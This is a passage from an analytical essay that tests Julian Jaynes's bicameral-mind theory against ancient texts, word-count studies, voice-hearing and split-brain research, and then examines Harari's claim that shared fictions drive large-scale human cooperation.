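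Even if scholars could perfectly separate the early passages from the late ones, the early passages might not show whether their composers were conscious. By about 750 BC, when Jaynes thinks consciousness was already developing, singers performed the old and new parts together. If a conscious singer could perform a passage that contains no introspection, a conscious composer could also have created it. The composer may just have preferred stories about what people did.

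### Mesopotamian tablets

Clay tablets largely avoid the problem of later additions, because nobody could add a line to a tablet that had been underground since 1700 BC. They also allow a comparison with the dates that Jaynes gives for each region:

| Text | Approximate date | Jaynes's date for the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| *Lament for Ur* | 2000–1900 BC | About 1400 BC |
| Old Babylonian *Gilgamesh* | 1800–1700 BC | About 1400 BC |
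| *Ludlul bēl nēmeqi* | 1300–1100 BC | About 1400 BC |
| *Tukulti-Ninurta Epic* | Late 1200s BC | About 1400 BC |
| *Dispute between a Man and His Ba* | 1900–1800 BC | Before the Middle Kingdom (about 2050 BC), and again after it |
| Amos | 800–750 BC | Between 1400 and 600 BC |
| Ecclesiastes | About 200 BC | Between 1400 and 600 BC |

Two of the Mesopotamian poems have dates that fit Jaynes's theory. The *Tukulti-Ninurta Epic* celebrates an Assyrian king's victory over Babylon, whose gods had abandoned their cities because they were angry with its ruler. Jaynes says this was the first time anyone wrote of gods forsaking human beings. In *Ludlul bēl nēmeqi* ("I will praise the lord of wisdom"), a man who has lost his health and position complains, "My god has forsaken me and disappeared." Jaynes takes both poems as signs that people had stopped hearing the gods.

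Poets were writing about absent gods long before 1400 BC, however. The Sumerian *Lament for Ur*, about the city's destruction, begins with a list of gods who have left their shrines. In another Sumerian poem, which survives in copies from around 1700 BC, a sufferer asks his personal god how long the god will neglect him. These complaints also have a simpler explanation. People who believed that a god protected their city or their health could explain the city's fall or their own illness by saying that the god had left, whether or not they had ever heard a voice.

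*Gilgamesh* is a more serious problem for Jaynes. The best-known version of this epic about a king of Uruk comes from a library of the seventh century BC, too late to test his theory, but parts of an Old Babylonian version survive on tablets about a thousand years older. In one passage, Gilgamesh tells a tavern-keeper that when his friend Enkidu died, he would not give up the body for burial because he thought Enkidu might rise at his cries. He kept it until a worm dropped from its nose. He says he has wandered in the wild ever since, always afraid of death. In another passage, Gilgamesh tells Enkidu that people will remember he took on the monster Huwawa if he dies fighting it.

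Gilgamesh recalls what he did, explains why he did it, describes a lasting fear and imagines the story that others will tell about him. A mistranslated word for "mind" could not explain this, because the passages depend mostly on ordinary words for weeping, waiting and wandering. The passages are at least three hundred years too early for the strong form of Jaynes's theory. Defenders could date the Mesopotamian breakdown to before 1800 BC, but then Hammurabi's Babylon, which Jaynes presents as bicameral, would already have been conscious.

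### An Egyptian argues with his soul

In the *Dispute between a Man and His Ba*, a man who is tired of life argues with his *ba*, the part of a person that the Egyptians thought survived death. The *ba* tells him to forget his worries and enjoy himself. He answers with poems about how much people despise him and how death now seems like recovering from an illness. At the end, the *ba* asks him to stop complaining and promises to stay with him.

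By Jaynes's own dating, an Egyptian of 1850 BC could have been conscious, because he lived after the first of the two breakdowns that Jaynes proposes for Egypt. The text therefore doesn't refute Jaynes just because the surviving papyrus is several centuries older than his general date of 1400 to 600 BC. In his book, Jaynes instead suggests reading the dialogue as a conversation with a hallucinated voice. Even if it is one, the man answers back, disagrees and describes his own despair. Either he has a mind-space, or he can do all this without one, in the very situation where Jaynes thinks it is needed.

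Evidence from before the first breakdown is harder to find. In an inscription from about 2300 BC, an official called Weni recounts his career and gives reasons for what happened in it. He says, for example, that the king had him investigate a queen because the king trusted him more than any other official. However, such inscriptions followed a set pattern and mainly list honours, so they are weaker evidence of introspection than Gilgamesh's grief.

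### Amos, Ecclesiastes and the Chinese songs

Much of the Hebrew Bible combines material from different periods, so Jaynes compares two books that he thinks had single authors and firm dates. He describes Amos as a shepherd who periodically bursts out with "Thus saith the Lord", and suspects that he was a leftover from the bicameral age. In Ecclesiastes, written some six hundred years later, the speaker says he saw in his heart that wisdom is better than folly. Jaynes also finds spatialized time in the passage about a time to be born and a time to die.

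These books differ in genre as well as date. Amos is prophecy and Ecclesiastes is a meditation on how to live, so the differences between them may not reflect a change over time. Haggai prophesied around 520 BC, after the change was supposedly complete, and he too announced the words of the Lord, including an instruction to the people to consider their ways. Amos is also less passive than Jaynes suggests. When God shows him a plague of locusts, he objects that Israel is too small to survive it, and God relents. Later, when a priest orders him to leave, he replies that he was no prophet but a herdsman until God took him from his flock. Amos seems to be explaining how he became a prophet, which suggests that he knew what a prophet was, although Jaynes thinks he did not.

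For China, Jaynes relies on the linguist Michael Carr, who compared four successive parts of the *Shijing*, or *Book of Songs*. Carr found that *xin*, the word for "heart", increasingly referred to something internal and mental. The Julian Jaynes Society takes this as evidence that people were becoming conscious during the early Zhou period, which began around 1050 BC. It lists no alternative interpretation, but differences in genre could also explain the change. The oldest songs are mostly hymns for royal temples, while many of the latest are about love, separation and complaint. People would have had more to say about their hearts in a song about a lost lover than in a hymn praising a dead king, even if their minds had not changed.

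The Society also cites Carr's study of the word *shi* as suggesting that people had once heard their ancestors speak. The word originally meant a corpse and came to mean a person who represented a dead ancestor in a ceremony. But such a ceremony would also make sense to people who had never heard their ancestors, perhaps more than to people who still could.

### Counting introspective words

A few researchers have tried to use measurements instead of selected passages. Raskovsky, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The emergence of the modern concept of introspection*, counted English words such as "think", "myself", "mind" and "felt" in texts from Homer to the twentieth century. The *Odyssey* scored higher than the *Iliad*, and later parts of the Bible scored higher than earlier ones. But the last volume of Proust's novel about memory scored much lower than they expected, and they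 concluded that their method might not work for modern literature. The low score also suggests that an author can be intensely introspective while using few of the counted words.

Diuk, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2012), in *A quantitative philology of introspection*, wanted a measure that did not depend on such a list. They used latent semantic analysis, which represents each word by a list of numbers (300 in this case) based on the documents in which it occurs. Words that tend to occur in similar documents get similar lists. The researchers derived the lists from 37,651 documents typical of American school and college reading. They then compared every word in an ancient text with "introspection", using a scale from −1 to 1:

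- A word scored 1 if its similarity to "introspection" was above 0.15, and 0 otherwise.
- The score for a passage was the average over 500 words. If 50 of them were close enough to "introspection", the passage scored 0.1.

The New Testament scored higher than the Old, and Augustine's *Confessions*, from about AD 398, scored higher still. Scores for Greek literature rose steeply until about 400–300 BC, then fell abruptly before a second, slower rise in Roman writing. Diuk and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to each rise, and the curves accounted for 92% of the variation in the first and 85% in the second. They did not find the same pattern in 200 basic words, such as those shared by many Indo-European languages.

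The differences between the biblical texts had p-values below one in a trillion. Those p-values come from comparing a great many passages, but for the historical question the sample is two collections and one autobiography. The researchers treated the whole Old Testament as a single document because its books are so hard to date. The rise within the New Testament roughly coincides with Paul's letters, which are about faith and conduct, whereas the Gospels before them are narratives. All the scores come from English translations and reflect which words occur together in modern American reading, so a translator who chose "mind" instead of "heart" could have changed the result.

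The fall in the score for Greek literature is the most informative result. If the score measured people's ability to introspect, the Greeks would have had to lose much of that ability soon after Aristotle. The score more likely reflects what people were writing about, and was probably high in the fourth century BC because so much of the surviving writing is philosophy. Diuk and colleagues say that such studies alone cannot confirm or refute Jaynes's claim about voices. They tested only the milder claim that the literature became more concerned with introspection.

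Dedović concentrated on Homer. In one study, Dedović took English versions of both epics by 17 translators and counted occurrences of 70 groups of words such as "know", "think", "plan" and "cunning". On average, these words occurred 68.2 times per 10,000 words in the *Iliad* and 91.9 times in the *Odyssey*, an increase of 35%. The translators differed in how many such words they used, but the gap between the epics was very similar across translators.

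That agreement shows that one translator did not create the gap, but two poems, however many times they are translated, are too few to show that the Greeks had changed. Dedović also chose the words without a second judge, and the list includes "crafty", "wily", "trick" and "guile". The *Odyssey* was bound to score highly on these because its hero survives by disguise and deceit. A spy thriller would probably contain more of them than a war novel published in the same year.

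The difference is much smaller in the Greek text. Dedović counted the mental nouns, including *thumos*, *phrenes*, *noos*, *psyche* and several words for the heart. They occur 837 times in the *Iliad* and 701 times in the shorter *Odyssey*, or 74.7 and 80.4 times per 10,000 words, an increase of 8%. If such words were scattered at random, two poems of these lengths would differ by at least this much about one time in six. *Psyche* alone accounts for nearly half of the increase. As Dedović notes, it has no role in thinking in Homer, and it is probably more common in the *Odyssey* because Odysseus visits the ghosts of the dead. *Noos*, the word closest to "mind", rises from 4.3 to 6.2 per 10,000 words, but that is 48 occurrences in the *Iliad* and 54 in the *Odyssey*.

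None of these counts includes the Mesopotamian and Egyptian texts from before 1400 BC, which matter most for Jaynes's dates. Mota, Pinheiro and colleagues (2016) included them in *The ontogeny of discourse structure mimics the development of literature*, which analyses 448 texts, 62 from Syria and Mesopotamia and 49 from Egypt. They turned each 30-word stretch into a network by linking every word to the next, then measured how soon words recurred and how many were connected by longer loops. They did the same with recordings of 135 healthy people and 65 patients with psychosis. Bronze Age texts repeated words at short range, as did children under 12 and the patients. Around 800 BC, the texts quickly became more like the speech of healthy adults.

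This date fits Jaynes fairly well, but the method measures repetition, not introspection. Mota and colleagues point out that short repeated phrases helped people memorise stories before writing was common, and that dating, translation and genre could all have affected the results. When they compared 28 texts in the original languages with their English translations, one of the four measures, for long-range loops, showed no correlation. Among the healthy speakers, schooling explained the differences better than age. The children and patients were also recounting memories when the researchers recorded them, so people can reminisce in language with the same structure as a Bronze Age text.

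## The evidence of hallucinated voices and the two brain hemispheres

A poem about a god speaking to a hero cannot show that anyone ever heard such a voice, so Jaynes also looked for traces of the bicameral mind in living people. He thought that the voices some people hear today and the differences between the two halves of the brain were remnants of it.

### Jaynes's brain model

In most people, the left hemisphere of the brain controls speech. Wernicke's area, near the back of the left temporal lobe, helps people understand what they hear. In his 1983 lecture, Jaynes suggested that the matching area on the right once stored the commands and advice a person had received, and combined them into a decision when habit was not enough. He supposed that the decision reached the left hemisphere, which managed speech and action, through the anterior commissure, a small bundle of fibres between the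 temporal lobes. Because this bundle has far fewer fibres than the corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, he thought the brain needed an efficient code, and he could think of none better than language. In his account, the person experienced the coded decision as a voice.

Jaynes's book gives two versions of this model. In the one he preferred, the right hemisphere put the decision into words. In the other, activity in the right hemisphere started the process, but the speech areas of the left hemisphere supplied the words.

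Jaynes relied partly on operations by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, whose awake patients sometimes heard voices when he passed a weak current through the right temporal lobe. These patients had epilepsy, so their brains may not have been typical. The current could also produce a voice by stimulating an area that the brain had never used for giving orders. Jaynes's other evidence is weaker. He notes that the right hemisphere is better at fitting blocks into a pattern or parts into a face, and adds that the gods' main function was to fit people into society, but these tasks have little in common except the word "fit".

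In 2007, three neurologists and a philologist, led by Andrea Cavanna, reassessed the theory after thirty years. Yanase (2010), in *A personal memo on The “bicameral mind” 30 years on*, quotes their conclusion that neurophysiological data provide "weak support" for a bicameral structure. Jaynes did not think the rest of his theory needed the brain model, so even a finding of no support would not have refuted the rest.

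### How many people hear voices

Jaynes told his audience that about half the population hears a voice at some time. He had also interviewed or corresponded with people who functioned normally but had suddenly gone through a period of hearing voices, usually religious ones. Recent reviews mostly give lower figures. *Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Persons With and Without a Need for Care* cites an overview of 17 studies with estimates from 0.6% to 84% and a median of 13.2%. *The “common” experience of voice-hearing and its relationship with shame and guilt* puts the rate at 10–15% of adults without a clinical disorder, while *A comprehensive review of auditory verbal hallucinations* gives 5–28% for the general population.

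Much of the variation comes from what researchers count. According to *External misattribution of internal thoughts and proneness to auditory hallucinations*, the figure is 2–4% if they count only voices that people hear while fully awake and with no sound to explain them. It rises as high as 84% if they include voices heard on the edge of sleep or under the influence of drugs, and mistakes such as thinking that someone in a crowd has called one's name. Surveys also differ in respondents' ages and the period the questions cover. A study of all kinds of hallucinations in 52 countries found rates from 0.8% in Vietnam to 31.4% in Nepal. People in Nepal may hallucinate more, but they may also have understood the question differently or felt freer to say yes.

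Even the strict figure means that millions of people without a psychotic illness have heard a voice, so many people in Ur or Mycenae plausibly did too. However, Jaynes thinks that voices were universal in early civilisation and made every decision that people could not make by habit. Most surveys record whether people have heard a voice, but little about what it was like. A woman who once heard her dead husband say her name counts as a voice-hearer, even though the voice made no decisions for her.

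### Voices in California, Accra and Chennai

Culture seems to affect what the voices say. For *Differences in voice-hearing experiences of people with psychosis in the USA, India and Ghana* (2015), the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and her colleagues interviewed 60 people with schizophrenia who heard voices, 20 each in San Mateo (California), Accra (Ghana) and Chennai (India). None of the Californians described the experience as mostly positive, and many heard violent or hateful voices, which they tended to regard as symptoms of a brain disease. In Accra, 16 of the 20 said they had heard God, and ten said the experience was mostly positive. In Chennai, 11 heard relatives, who often told them to do household tasks.

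Relatives who give orders and a God who gives advice are much closer to Jaynes's account than the voices in California. The interviews make it more believable that people who expected gods to speak would hear them and often find them helpful. But 20 people per city is a small sample, and all of them were ill. Some of the difference may also come from what people were willing to tell an interviewer. A churchgoer in Accra has good reason to mention God's voice and leave out an obscene one, while a patient in California may have learned to describe voices as a doctor would.

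The interviews are also evidence against the idea that people must obey a voice they believe is a god. People in all three cities could describe their voices, judge whether they were good or bad, and explain where they thought the voices came from.

### Scanning people while they hear voices

Researchers can look for the source of the voices by scanning people who signal when a voice starts and stops. In *Auditory verbal hallucinations predominantly activate the right inferior frontal area*, Sommer, Diederen and colleagues (2008) scanned 24 right-handed patients with psychosis while they hallucinated, and again while they silently thought of words. During the voices, the most extensive activity was in the right-hand counterpart of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that helps produce speech. The right superior temporal gyrus, roughly where Jaynes's model places the source of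 the voices, was also active, but the left superior temporal gyrus and Broca's area itself were not. When the patients thought of words, activity was mainly in the usual language areas on the left.

Later studies suggest that the right hemisphere plays a less special role in hallucinated voices. Jardri, Pouchet and colleagues (2011), in *Cortical activations during auditory verbal hallucinations in schizophrenia*, pooled ten studies with 68 patients and found activity on both sides of the brain, including in Broca's area. A second meta-analysis, by Kühn and Gallinat (2012), also found activity in the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides. This pattern is not limited to people with psychosis. Diederen, Daalman and colleagues (2012) compared 21 patients with 21 voice-hearers who had no psychosis, and found that many of the same areas on both sides were active in both groups.

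The Julian Jaynes Society counts activity in both temporal lobes as "bicameral" and says it supports the brain model. Its example is a scan of one child with schizophrenia. But both temporal lobes also respond when someone listens to a real voice, so almost any theory would predict activity on both sides when someone seems to hear one. Better evidence for Jaynes would be activity that began on the right and then crossed to the left through the anterior commissure. Ordinary functional MRI is poorly suited to showing that sequence, because the changes in blood flow it tracks take several seconds.

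The results of Sommer and colleagues seem to fit Jaynes's theory better, but they have another explanation. The more negative a patient's voices were, the more the activity leaned to the right, and Sommer and colleagues suggest that the right hemisphere may produce the short, insulting phrases that patients often hear. Jaynes's theory requires it to have produced advice on when to plant and whom to fight. In his second version of the theory, the left hemisphere supplied the words, so activity in Broca's area would not contradict it. But with both versions available, it is hard to think of a scan that would count against him.

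Listening tests raise the same difficulty. When people hear a different syllable in each ear at once, they usually report the one in the right ear, which has the stronger connection to the left hemisphere. Patients who hallucinate frequently tend not to show this advantage. According to the review *Hallucinations*, Hugdahl and colleagues took this to mean that the voices arise in the left temporal lobe and interfere with its processing of real speech. *Auditory verbal hallucinations related to altered long-range synchrony of gamma-band oscillations* instead proposes that the auditory areas on the two sides are too strongly coupled. The first explanation conflicts with Jaynes's preferred version, which places the source of the voices in the right hemisphere. The second involves communication between the hemispheres but does not require the right one to give orders.

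### Voices as misattributed inner speech

People who hear voices may be talking to themselves without realising it. The British psychologist Christopher Frith developed the best-known version of this idea. When someone speaks or moves, her brain predicts the result and so treats it as her own doing, which helps explain why people can't tickle themselves. If the prediction fails during inner speech, her own words may seem to come from somebody else.

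Some evidence suggests that people use their speech muscles when they hear voices. Bick and Kinsbourne (1987) asked 18 hallucinating patients with schizophrenia to open their mouths wide, which makes it hard to form words, and 14 reported that the voices went away. In a 1990 follow-up, Green and Kinsbourne found that humming reduced the voices but opening the mouth did not. These results fit only loosely with the account that the voices are inner speech people don't recognize as their own, since humming may distract people or mask the voices. The account also has to explain why the voice often belongs to someone the person knows, and why most of the person's inner speech still feels like their own.

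*The modular mind and psychiatry* describes a version of Frith's account that almost reverses Jaynes's model. In this version, the left hemisphere produces the inner dialogue, and the right fails to recognise it as the person's own.

Jaynes could accept that the voices were misattributed inner speech and keep most of his theory. A Sumerian farmer might have talked silently to himself, taken the words for his god's and obeyed them. A cricket's nervous system can tell the cricket's own chirp from another's, so telling one's own speech from another's, or failing to, need not require introspection. But if the voices were misattributed inner speech, the bicameral mind no longer needs a special division of labour between the hemispheres, so the imaging evidence can neither support it nor count against it.

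### The split brain

In his book, Jaynes also cites patients whose hemispheres can act almost like two people after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves connecting them, to treat severe epilepsy. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who began studying these patients in the 1960s, explains how to test one hemisphere at a time. The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at, and it also controls her left hand. When Gazzaniga flashed a picture on the left, patients said they had seen nothing, but they could point to a similar object.

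In Gazzaniga's most famous test, a patient saw a snow scene on the left and a bird's foot on the right. The patient then chose from a set of pictures, picking a shovel with the left hand and a chicken with the right. When Gazzaniga asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow, so the patient made up a reason from what was available. Gazzaniga calls this tendency of the left hemisphere *the interpreter*.

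The interpreter also looks for patterns that don't exist. In one experiment, participants guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so someone who always guessed "top" would be right 80% of the time. Most people look for a sequence and guess "top" only about 80% of the time, so they are right on about 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Rats learn to choose the top every time, and so does the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient.

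Jaynes's thief who blames his theft on poverty explains himself much as the patient with the shovel does, so the interpreter is good evidence for Jaynes's claim that people often invent the stories they tell about themselves. It is weaker evidence for his model of the brain. The patient's right hemisphere had made a choice that the left had no information about. A bicameral person should hear a voice in that situation, but the patient heard none and took the choice to be his own.

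The right hemisphere is also poor at speech. In Gazzaniga's first three patients, it could match words to pictures and even spell and rhyme, but he later concluded that most people's right hemispheres can't manage even rudimentary language. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about these patients, rates its abilities more highly and suggests it can follow fairly complicated instructions. One patient, J.W., began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery. Children who lose the left hemisphere early often learn to talk using the right, so an ancient childhood might in principle have trained both hemispheres, though no one has evidence that it did.

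### New patients

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and one, BT, who had kept about a centimetre at the back. The anterior commissure, Jaynes's proposed route between the hemispheres, was intact in all four. When an experimenter touched a finger of TJ, one of the patients with a complete cut, she could show the place with the same hand in all 26 trials, but could show the matching place on her other hand in only 4 of 30. She could name objects in her right hand, but when she held one in her left, she said she felt nothing.

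So an intact anterior commissure was not enough to get the name of an object from TJ's right hemisphere into her speech. Her right hemisphere may not have had the name to send, since her left hand followed only 4 of 12 spoken instructions, although it copied all 9 gestures she saw. The tests also involved touch and sight, so the anterior commissure might still carry heard speech. But Jaynes supports his route with research on monkeys, and Gazzaniga warns that the commissure carries visual information in monkeys but not in people.

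BT is a more serious problem for the model. Six years after surgery he showed no disconnection in any test, and located touches across his hands in all 10 trials. One patient can't establish a rule, and nobody tested him soon after the operation, so his brain may have reorganised by the time of the tests. Still, if a centimetre of corpus callosum can be enough to keep the hemispheres working together, it is hard to see why a Sumerian with an intact one would have needed a voice to carry decisions from one hemisphere to the other.

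### Is a hemisphere that cannot speak conscious?

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the textbook account in *Split brain*, an extensive study of two patients. The patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could report that something had appeared, wherever it was in the field, and they reported its position, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered in words or with either hand. This held even when they were confident of their answers. Pinto, Neville and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) again argued in *Visual integration across fixation* that conscious processes remain unified.

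Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, reply that the hemispheres may be passing each other hints, which they call *cross-cueing*. An earlier patient, L.B., could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took steadily longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz and colleagues object that the 2017 study gave no response times for spoken answers, which could have revealed cross-cueing. They also point out that split-brain patients find a target about twice as fast when the search display is spread across both sides instead of one, while people with intact brains are no faster.

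Bekir and colleagues side with Volz, because their three patients with a fully cut corpus callosum showed the classic deficits. The results from TJ are convincing, but some of the others rest on very few trials. One patient, NR, named three of five objects in his left hand when guessing would have produced one, and Bekir and colleagues count this as chance because the p-value was 0.058. With only five trials, that p-value is no reason to think he was guessing.

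De Haan and colleagues agreed that the evidence cannot yet show whether these patients have one stream of consciousness or two, and that leading theories give different answers. If there is only one, the right hemisphere contributes to the experience of a person who can talk, and so provides no example of consciousness without speech. If there are two, the answer depends on the sense of "conscious":

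- **Access consciousness.** The right hemisphere can match a picture to a related idea, remember it and choose an object. This is probably enough on Block's definition, which does not require speech.
- **Phenomenal consciousness.** Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that such advanced visual thinking could go on without consciousness. Blindsight is a reason for caution, but blindsight patients can do far less with what they don't report seeing. The right hemisphere is also half of a brain that had experiences before the operation, and it would be strange if cutting its connections had ended them.
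- **Introspective consciousness.** The best evidence comes from a teenager known as P.S., whom Gazzaniga, LeDoux and their colleague Donald Wilson studied in the 1970s. They directed questions to his right hemisphere and let his left hand answer with letter tiles. Asked what job he wanted, he spelled out "automobile race". Aloud, he said he wanted to be a draughtsman.

A wish about one's own future is at least close to introspection. But P.S. had an unusual right hemisphere that could read and spell, so his case shows that a person can express such a wish without speech, not that a person can do so without language. Even a right hemisphere with no remaining language would have spent years connected to one that had it. Introspection in such a hemisphere could count against the claim that introspection consists in linguistic thought, but not against Jaynes's claim that people must first learn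 to introspect through language.

### Hearing voices and introspecting

Studying modern voice-hearers can't test that claim either, because nearly all of them can introspect. *A comprehensive review of auditory verbal hallucinations* cites a survey in which about three quarters of people who reported hallucinatory experiences had no psychotic disorder. Many people with schizophrenia also wonder whether their voices are real, remember when the voices began and worry about what they will say next. L.B. could even describe the silent counting he used to get around the effects of his operation.

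Even if archaeologists proved that everyone in Hammurabi's Babylon heard a god every day, this would not establish Jaynes's theory. A Babylonian whose god told him to sell his ox might have obeyed without a thought, or he might have lain awake wondering why the god had said it. Jaynes's theory requires that no Babylonian ever wondered in this way.

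## Harari's shared fictions and the studies of human cooperation

Jaynes thought that hallucinated voices held the first towns together. Harari (2011) also wants to explain how large numbers of strangers cooperate, but he argues in *Sapiens* that they do so by believing the same stories. He traces this ability to a change in human thinking and language about 70,000 years ago. His theory does not require anyone to have heard voices or lacked an inner life.

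### From lions to guardian spirits

According to Harari, people living in East Africa 150,000 years ago looked like us and had brains as big as ours, but did nothing very remarkable. Their descendants later spread across the world and replaced every other kind of human, and he thinks language was the main reason. Other animals communicate too. Green monkeys have one call for eagles, which makes other monkeys look up, and another for lions, which sends them up a tree. But a person can say that she saw a lion this morning near the bend in the river, following a herd of bison, and her friends can then discuss whether to go there.

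Harari thinks the ability to gossip was even more useful. Members of a band need to know who is honest, who cheats and who hates whom. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a band of 50 has 1,225 relationships to keep track of, and a band of 150 has 11,175. People learn through gossip about relationships they haven't seen firsthand. Harari believes this allowed human bands to outgrow the typical chimpanzee troop of 20 to 50, but only up to about 150, because most people can't know or gossip about more people than that. A company of a hundred soldiers can rely mainly on personal acquaintance, but a division of thousands needs ranks and rules.

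Harari says that fiction was "probably" what let humans cooperate in groups larger than 150. Many animals can warn each other about a lion, but only humans can say that the lion is the guardian spirit of their tribe. Praying to spirits leaves less time to look for food, but shared stories let people who have never met believe in the same thing. Two Catholics who are strangers can go on crusade together, and a Serb may risk his life for another Serb he does not know. People can also change their stories much faster than evolution can change their genes. Harari gives the example of an imaginary woman, born in Berlin in 1900, who lives to be a hundred and experiences five political systems with the same DNA.

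Harari soon drops the "probably" and says *any* large-scale human cooperation has its roots in common myths. This is a much bolder claim than saying that myths helped people cooperate.

### What is Peugeot?

Harari's main example is the French carmaker Peugeot SA, which built more than 1.5 million cars in 2008 and employed about 200,000 people, most of them strangers to one another. He asks what the company consists of. If someone scrapped every Peugeot, the company would go on making new ones. If a disaster killed all its workers and destroyed its factories, it could borrow money, hire people and rebuild. But if a judge dissolved it, the company would vanish at once, even though its factories and workers remained. Something similar happened in 2021, when Peugeot SA merged into Fiat Chrysler, which then changed its name to Stellantis. The old company no longer existed, but its factories kept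 making Peugeots.

Harari concludes that Peugeot SA existed only in people's shared imagination but still affected what they did. In thirteenth-century France, a man who borrowed money for a wagon workshop that then failed could lose his house and his cow. When Armand Peugeot set up his company in 1896, customers and lenders could sue the company but not him, which made it less risky to start building cars. Harari compares the lawyer who drew up the papers to a priest consecrating bread, because each performs the correct ritual and millions of people then behave as if something new exists.

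The example shows that an agreed idea can change behaviour, but not that people have to believe a myth to cooperate. A worker on the assembly line needs to expect her wages, but she doesn't need an opinion about whether companies really exist.

### A mutation, perhaps

Harari writes of the cause of the Cognitive Revolution, "We're not sure." He reports that the most commonly believed theory is that accidental mutations rewired the brain, and says that, as far as anyone can tell, this happened to our species and not to the Neanderthals by pure chance. But he then calls the change "the Tree of Knowledge mutation" and discusses its consequences as if it had certainly occurred. Some readers drop his caution about whether it did. The website Farnam Street, for example, states in its summary of the book that "our DNA showed a mutation" and presents only the reason for it as unknown.

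Harari could give up the mutation without losing much, because his argument depends on what people became able to say, however that ability arose. Coulardeau (2018), in *Y. N. Harari, From Sapiens to Deus*, objects to the idea of a sudden revolution and argues that language and the mind developed together over more than 200,000 years. His own account matches three families of languages to three migrations out of Africa. It is very speculative, but one can accept his objection without it. If he is right about the slow development, shared stories may also have developed gradually, and Harari would have to explain why they had such dramatic effects only later.

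### What Harari means by consciousness

Harari does not say that people became conscious during the Cognitive Revolution. In *Sapiens*, he describes humans of two million years ago as anxious mothers, carefree children and weary elders, who loved and played as chimpanzees and elephants did. In *Homo Deus*, he calls the mind "a flow of subjective experiences, such as pain, pleasure, anger, and love" (quoted in Integral World's *Decoupling of sensation, emotion and thought from consciousness*). In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and consciousness as the ability to feel things such as pain and joy, and adds that mammals solve most of their problems by feeling things. This is phenomenal consciousness, and he plainly doesn't think it requires language.

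In his lecture *The Politics of Consciousness*, Harari also defines consciousness as the capacity to suffer. Pain, he says, is only a sensation, while suffering is the mind's rejection of what it feels and its wish for something else. A child may cry while eating a delicious apple because she wanted ice cream. If a creature could feel warmth but never mind anything, it would be conscious under his other definition but not this one. Harari admits that it is an open question whether conscious beings can ever have experiences without preferring one thing to another. Neither definition mentions words, and a hungry baby can want milk that isn't there without having a word for it.

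In the same lecture, he cites the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, a 2012 statement by a group of neuroscientists that all mammals and birds, and some other animals such as octopuses, have the brain structures that generate consciousness. He asks whether cows can suffer *as much* as humans, and warns that an unproven belief that human consciousness is superior may have caused more suffering than any other idea.

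Readers can still come away thinking that Harari has explained the origin of consciousness. In BusinessTech's *In contemplation of Sapiens* (2026), the business consultant David Buckham writes that the Cognitive Revolution gave humans a form of consciousness different from that of other animals, and that "the mind truly came into being" through it. He is disappointed that Harari can't explain how this happened. Harari's language makes the mistake easy. He named the mutation after the tree in Genesis whose fruit made Adam and Eve realise they were naked, and he suggests that nobody could have taught English or the theory of evolution to people who lived before it. But those people could still have been conscious as we are, because a person can feel pain or wonder why she lost her temper without being able to understand evolution.

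Shared fictions and introspection may be connected. Harari writes that religion asks us to believe in something, whereas money "asks us to believe that other people believe in something" (quoted by Michael Rosen in the Washington Examiner's *Onward and Upward*). A shopkeeper who accepts a coin because she expects others to accept it has a belief about other people's beliefs. If Bermúdez is right that thinking about thoughts requires a public language, then language may have made possible both money and the examination of one's own reasons. This still would not show that people who share a fiction must also introspect, since Jaynes thought that his bicameral farmers shared their gods with the whole town but could not introspect.

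Harari's recent remarks about artificial intelligence depend on the same distinction between words and feelings. At Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people. But he said there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", at least for now, even though an AI that has read countless love poems may describe love better than any lover. He said that he, like many people, notices words forming sentences in his mind and identifies with them. In October, The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reported him asking whether each of us is made of words "or of something beyond words". If a system can have language without feeling, language is not sufficient for consciousness in his sense. He thinks animals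 show that it is not necessary either.

### Do stories and gods make people cooperate?

Researchers have tested parts of Harari's claim about cooperation by studying the Agta, who live by hunting, fishing and gathering in the Philippines. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues recorded stories from Agta elders for *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (2017). In one story, the sun and the moon fight over which should light the sky. The moon proves as strong as the sun, so they agree to take turns. The researchers also looked at 89 stories from seven hunter-gatherer societies and found that about 70% concerned how people should behave towards one another.

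They then asked nearly 300 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers and had them play a game in which each person received some rice to keep or share with others in the camp. People shared more in camps with a larger proportion of good storytellers. When asked whom they would like to live with, people were almost twice as likely to choose a skilled storyteller as a less skilled one. Good storytellers also had, on average, 0.53 more living children.

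These results suggest that stories can encourage sharing, but they do not show that the stories came before the generosity. Generous people may attract storytellers to their camps, or have more evenings free to listen to them. The study also provides little evidence about cooperation between strangers, because the people sharing rice lived in the same camp. It also does not show that listeners must believe a story for it to encourage cooperation, as Harari's theory requires. A child can learn from the tale of the sun and the moon that taking turns is good without believing that the two ever fought, just as children learn from Aesop without believing that foxes talk.

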